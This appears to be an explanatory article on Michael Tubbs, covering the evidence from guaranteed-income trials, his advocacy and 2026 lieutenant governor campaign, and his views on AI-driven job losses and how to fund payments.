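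Recipients' labor force participation was 4.1 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower. They used most of the extra time for leisure.

These results also weaken the explanation from the Stockton interviews. If cash let people hold out for better work, recipients should have ended up in better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about job quality and could rule out even small improvements. They found no significant effect on degrees earned, though the estimates were generally larger for younger participants. A few people like Kent may well have benefited, but too few did to change the average.

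Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group, much as distress did in Stockton. The pandemic may not be the only reason Stockton's gains faded. People may also get used to the money.

The payments in this trial were twice as large as Stockton's, so the effect on work may have been larger too. The Compton Pledge, in Southern California, made payments closer in size to Stockton's, giving 698 households about $500 a month for two years, according to Stanford University's *Guaranteed income can lower household spending while reducing debt* (2025). Vivalt and colleagues note that it moderately reduced recipients' income from other sources. But they cite another trial, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, where payments of $400 a month for less than a year had no significant effect on employment or hours.

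Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared 30 randomized trials from 2017 to 2025. On average, payments raised the share of people employed by 0.8 percentage points. But half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and their results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by 3.2 points on average. The larger trials deserve more weight, but the largest, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its participants.

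Economic Security Project, SEED's first funder, reads the evidence differently. Its 2026 paper, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. It also emphasizes the number of programs in which full-time work increased, which is a poor measure of the money's effect because full-time work also increased in Stockton's comparison group.

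In 2021, Tubbs told CapRadio the idea that $500 a month would make people stop working "is a lie". He is right that most people keep working. Even in the OpenResearch trial, which paid $1,000 a month, only about 4% of recipients left the labor market because of the payments. But the best evidence now suggests that such payments moderately reduce work, and Stockton's results are too imprecise to rule this out.

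None of these trials shows what a permanent program would do. People have little reason to give up a career for a payment that ends in two years, but they might behave differently if it lasted for life. Paying $500 a month to all 300,000 people in Stockton would cost about $1.8 billion a year, and the taxes to fund this would also affect work. Landlords and shops might raise prices if all their customers had more to spend, an effect that a trial with 125 recipients could not detect. Landry (2024), writing for the Jain Family Institute, which supports guaranteed income and helped SEED, warns against treating pilots like drug trials, where success in a small group is a reason to give the treatment to everyone.

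## Work since 2021, and his views on automation and AI

After his 2020 defeat, Tubbs campaigned for guaranteed income through a coalition of mayors, a post with the governor and his own nonprofit. As mayor, he had presented the payments as help for working people who could not pay the rent. By 2024, he was also calling for them as preparation for job losses from AI.

### Mayors for a Guaranteed Income

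Tubbs founded this coalition in 2020, while he was still mayor, to promote pilots like Stockton's in other cities. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey gave it about $18 million that year, according to Thorbecke's *AI is threatening Americans’ jobs. Could guaranteed income provide a safety net?* That was more than four times the budget of the Stockton trial.

The coalition had more than 60 participating cities by 2022. During the 2026 campaign, LA Focus reported that its members included more than 200 mayors, plus county and state officials. Joining requires little of a mayor, so the number of programs is a better measure of the coalition's reach. Tubbs told Code for America's *Why Government Feels Broken* (2026) that 80 or 90 governments were piloting some form of guaranteed income. He gave Henderson higher figures of over 100 pilots and over $300 million distributed. These are his own counts,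 and some of the programs might have started without him.

Tubbs said that governments now fund about 90% of guaranteed-income programs. In Stockton, he said, he had struggled to raise private money for the payments because foundations wanted to pay for research, and at one point he had more money for the evaluation than for residents. He thinks donors should pay for the first tests of an idea and governments should pay to expand it.

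Public funding also made the programs easier to attack. In 2024 Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Harris County, which includes Houston, over a program funded with federal pandemic aid. He called it "plainly unconstitutional" and an abuse of public funds. Nobody could have made that charge against Stockton's payments, which were privately funded. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, wrote that cities in 35 states had followed Stockton, but Republicans then tried to ban the programs and left the movement "on life support".

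### Adviser to Newsom, and End Poverty in California

Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Tubbs as an unpaid special adviser on economic mobility and opportunity in March 2021. Tubbs says that he worked with Newsom to make California the first state to fund basic income programs, and that they set up $1 billion in savings accounts for first graders. An adviser can't pass a budget, so most of the credit for both belongs to Newsom and the legislature.

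Some of his work was administrative. He told Code for America that the state's tax agency, the Franchise Tax Board, had needed changes before it could send people money. He also pushed for a single application for all state benefits, because he saw no reason for families to give the government the same information five times. He didn't get it, and he blamed legal and privacy rules more than technology.

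It is unclear whether or when Tubbs's role as special adviser to Governor Newsom ended. Code for America described him as Newsom's adviser in February 2026, and CalMatters did so in June. But in April he wrote that he "was" the governor's special adviser, in a questionnaire for *Michael Tubbs* (2026), a voter guide by the San Francisco group GrowSF.

Tubbs launched End Poverty in California (EPIC) in February 2022 with a 51-page plan, published by Stanford, to overhaul the state's social programs. In Capital & Main's *There’s a Real, Live Plan to End Poverty in California*, he said he wanted to know whether California was unable or unwilling to end poverty. Democrats held the governor's office and both houses of the legislature, so they had no opposition party to blame. He argued that poor people needed an organized constituency, with votes or money, that would hurt politicians who ignored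 it. He said the police unions already had that kind of power.

EPIC's best-known activity was a listening tour of the state's 58 counties, inspired by Robert F. Kennedy's visits to poor communities in the 1960s. The group turned what it heard into proposals and backed them with testimony and rallies. Axios' *Progressive hero seeks political comeback in California* credits it with helping to move several through the legislature. Newsom signed one bill EPIC supported, which strengthened protection against eviction and closed a loophole in the state's cap on rent increases. The law is a real change for tenants, though it falls far short of ending poverty in California, the aim in the group's name, and it's hard to say how much EPIC contributed to its passage.

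### The 2026 race for lieutenant governor

Tubbs announced his candidacy for lieutenant governor in July 2024, almost two years before the primary. He told Axios that people's stories on the tour had made him think about running again. The lieutenant governor stands in when the governor is out of state, and ABC News' *Former mayor known for guaranteed income programs launches bid* called the job mostly ceremonial. But the lieutenant governor also sits on the governing boards of the University of California, California State University and the community colleges, and on the State Lands Commission, which oversees public land.

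Tubbs built his platform around those seats, with housing as his first priority. He wanted universities to lease unused land for 50 to 99 years to developers who would build affordable homes on it, and to put part of the rent toward student aid and campus maintenance. He also promised never to vote for higher tuition. CalMatters noted that he did not explain at an April debate how he would replace the lost revenue. Rent from the land leases could replace some of it, but it would take years to build the homes and collect much rent.

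Guaranteed income was lower on his list. Because a lieutenant governor can't introduce bills, he cited Newsom as a model for promoting basic income. Newsom had used the same office to back a ballot initiative legalizing marijuana.

He also ran on his record in Stockton, with some exaggeration. He told GrowSF that work he had led reduced the city's unemployment rate from around 15% in 2012 to about 5.7% in 2019. The rate had already fallen to 7.3% by early 2018, about a year into his term as mayor, so most of the improvement came too early for his programs to explain.

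His endorsements included SEIU California, a powerful union, and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass. The leading Democrats differed little on policy, according to CalMatters. Josh Fryday, who ran the state's volunteer programs, had raised nearly $4 million, and the state treasurer, Fiona Ma, about $2.8 million. Both Newsom, whom Tubbs advised, and Stockton mayor Christina Fugazi endorsed Fryday.

In California's top-two primary, the two candidates with the most votes advance to the November election, regardless of party. The California Secretary of State (2026) certified the June 2 results on July 10.

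| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona Ma | Democratic | 1,631,935 | 19.1% |
| Gloria Romero | Republican | 1,521,181 | 17.8% |
| Josh Fryday | Democratic | 1,256,824 | 14.7% |
| Michael Tubbs | Democratic | 1,132,160 | 13.3% |
| Oliver Ma | Democratic | 621,147 | 7.3% |

Tubbs missed second place by about 389,000 votes. Competition on the left may explain part of that gap. Oliver Ma, a civil rights attorney endorsed by the Democratic Socialists of America's California branch, won 621,000 votes, and Tubbs would have needed almost two thirds of those to advance. Nobody knows how many would have gone to him, and Fryday could also have gained from a smaller field. Still, it was a respectable result for a candidate who had been out of office for more than five years. Fiona Ma beat Romero easily in November.

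### What he has said about automation and AI

Tubbs announced the Stockton trial in October 2017, when basic income was popular in Silicon Valley as an answer to automation. The next day, reporters asked him about it at a conference in San Francisco. "Basic income isn't about a scary future where robots run everything," he replied, according to BuzzFeed News' *Basic Income Isn't Just About Robots*. He said it was about working people who could not afford rent today, such as migrant workers, service workers and Uber and Lyft drivers. He credited the idea not to technologists but to Martin Luther King Jr., who had called for a guaranteed income in his 1967 book *Where Do We Go from Here*.

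His office soon took automation seriously, though, and hired Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, to study how AI would change work in the city. The consultants began interviewing local officials, employers and educators in May 2018. Martinho-Truswell, Asare and colleagues published their estimates in *AI and the Future of Work in Stockton* in 2019.

| Period | Jobs that automation could affect | Share of Stockton's 130,673 jobs |
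|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 17,039 | 13% |
| 5 to 15 years | 70,688 | 54% |
| 15 years and beyond | 80,370 | 62% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so the periods must overlap, and many jobs must be counted in more than one. The 62% figure is not a forecast of unemployment, because an affected job is not necessarily lost. If software takes over a warehouse clerk's stock records, the clerk may spend more time on deliveries, or the employer may need three clerks instead of four, putting one out of work.

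The consultants expected construction, transportation and manufacturing to have the most affected jobs. They looked only at AI built for specific tasks, and wrote that most researchers thought AI able to think and act like a person was at least several decades away. This makes the study dated, and its list of industries is a poor guide to the effects on office work. Semafor reported that much of the worry was about office work by 2026.

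Martinho-Truswell and colleagues recommended retraining, AI teaching in schools and colleges, and incentives for AI companies to move to Stockton. They also proposed a Stockton AI Council of up to 15 people from government, education and business, and said the city should report to it on its plans. It is unclear whether the city set one up. On the cash trial, they advised the city to explain how a basic income might help residents through changes in their work, which was close to the argument Tubbs had played down in 2017. Tubbs contributed a quotation saying that "cities are where the rubber meets the road", because people who lose their jobs will take their questions to city hall before they take them to Washington.

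By 2024, Tubbs was making the argument about automation himself, telling Thorbecke that governments should have payments in place before AI displaces workers because they design policy badly in a crisis. Thorbecke's article cites an International Monetary Fund warning that AI could affect some 40% of the world's jobs. Later in the article, Tubbs urges action before AI has "taken" 40% of them, although a job affected by AI is not necessarily lost.

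He thought the federal government should pay, and suggested sources of money such as a tax on legalized cannabis and a data dividend, a payment to the public funded by charging companies that profit from people's data. He also mentioned "some sort of robot tax or AI tax", which would charge companies for using the technology.

In 2025 he went further, in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*. He argued that everyone should own part of AI because its value comes from everyone's data and experience: "People who are going to be harmed have to have an ownership stake." Unlike a tax, a stake rises in value with the companies' profits and may give owners a say in how a company behaves. Tubbs did not say how the public would acquire one. Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, is a partial model. The article also says that Tubbs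 "ran an AI project" in Stockton that the magazine had featured in 2020, apparently a mistaken reference to the guaranteed-income trial.

As a candidate in 2026, he told Henderson that he supported a data dividend "because data powers AI and tech profits". He listed it with higher property taxes on businesses and an extension of a temporary income tax on high earners, which are more conventional ways to raise money. He did not give a rate for the dividend or say how much it would raise. Paying $500 a month to one million displaced workers would cost $6 billion a year. In LA Focus he warned of widespread job displacement and called for retraining, corporate accountability and guaranteed income.

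AI was still a minor theme of his campaign. He did not mention it in his answers to GrowSF or on his campaign website's *Issues* page, where he argued for guaranteed income on grounds of poverty alone.

He also sees uses for the technology. In February 2026 he told Code for America that he was working on a tool called Civic AI, then being tested with a couple of cities, which would search a city's old plans and records and help staff draft reports and grant applications. In these interviews he discussed AI's effects on jobs, wealth and public services, but not the safety concerns of many AI researchers, such as systems escaping human control.

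### Is guaranteed income an answer to job losses from AI?

Some critics reject the premise that AI will cause mass unemployment. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argues that it won't, even if it transforms the economy, and that a basic income would itself leave more people jobless. Evidence from 2026 on young workers is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Tubbs's original argument doesn't depend on who is right, because some working people will still be unable to pay their rent even if AI destroys few jobs.

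If AI does destroy many jobs, $500 a month is far too little to replace the lost income. The typical Stockton recipient already had an income almost four times as large. The New Republic points out that American pilot programs rarely pay more than about $1,000 a month, and that supporters usually describe the money as a bridge to better work. The money would be little use for that purpose if there were no jobs to move into. Tubbs accepts part of this. He told Code for America that $500 can't replace the existing safety net, and he wants retraining as well.

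Larger payments are possible. Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Elon Musk has called for a federal "universal high income" and predicts that AI will produce so many goods that the payments will not cause inflation. But to fund this, governments would have to tax the companies that grow rich from AI, or take a share of them, and those companies would probably resist. Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, dismissed Musk's call as "a marketing tactic", according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*.

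The pilots provide little evidence of what such payments would do after mass layoffs, because most recipients could still look for work in a functioning job market. Stockton's pilot came closest to testing this during the pandemic year, but the results from that year are hard to interpret.

Money also can't replace everything a job provides. Joe Biden made this objection in 2017, writing that Silicon Valley executives who favored a basic income were "selling American workers short". Alondra Nelson, who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The New Republic that work also gives people a community and an identity, and that cash doesn't make up for losing them. In reply to Biden's argument, Tubbs said that there was something good about work, but not about "working and not making money", and that people have dignity when they can pay their bills. This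 is a good answer for a cleaner who might be able to drop one of two jobs, but a much weaker one for someone whose occupation has disappeared, which is the case Nelson has in mind.

Other critics would rather help displaced workers directly. Unemployment insurance already does this, and the government could make it more generous. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that unemployment insurance misses many people whom AI may hurt, because benefits depend on a record of past employment. A graduate who can't find a first job has no such record, and people out of work for a long time may not be covered either. An unconditional payment would reach both groups. But insurance tied to past wages would usually pay more than $500 a month to an experienced worker who has just lost a good salary.

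Several Democrats want the government to provide jobs instead. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) proposes taxing AI to pay for a mass employment program. Tom Steyer, who finished third in the 2026 primary for governor of California, promised a well-paid job with benefits to every worker affected by AI. His campaign's *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* would have funded these jobs with a "token tax" of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that big technology companies process. Tubbs wants to tax the same industry, so he differs from them mainly on how to spend the money.

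A job would address Nelson's objection better than a check would, and it would pay more than any pilot has. It would also be much harder to provide, because the state would have to find useful work for thousands of people with different skills, and officials would have to decide whether each person had lost their job to AI, a recession or a bad manager. A guaranteed income avoids that decision, but it spreads the money over many people who have lost nothing to AI.
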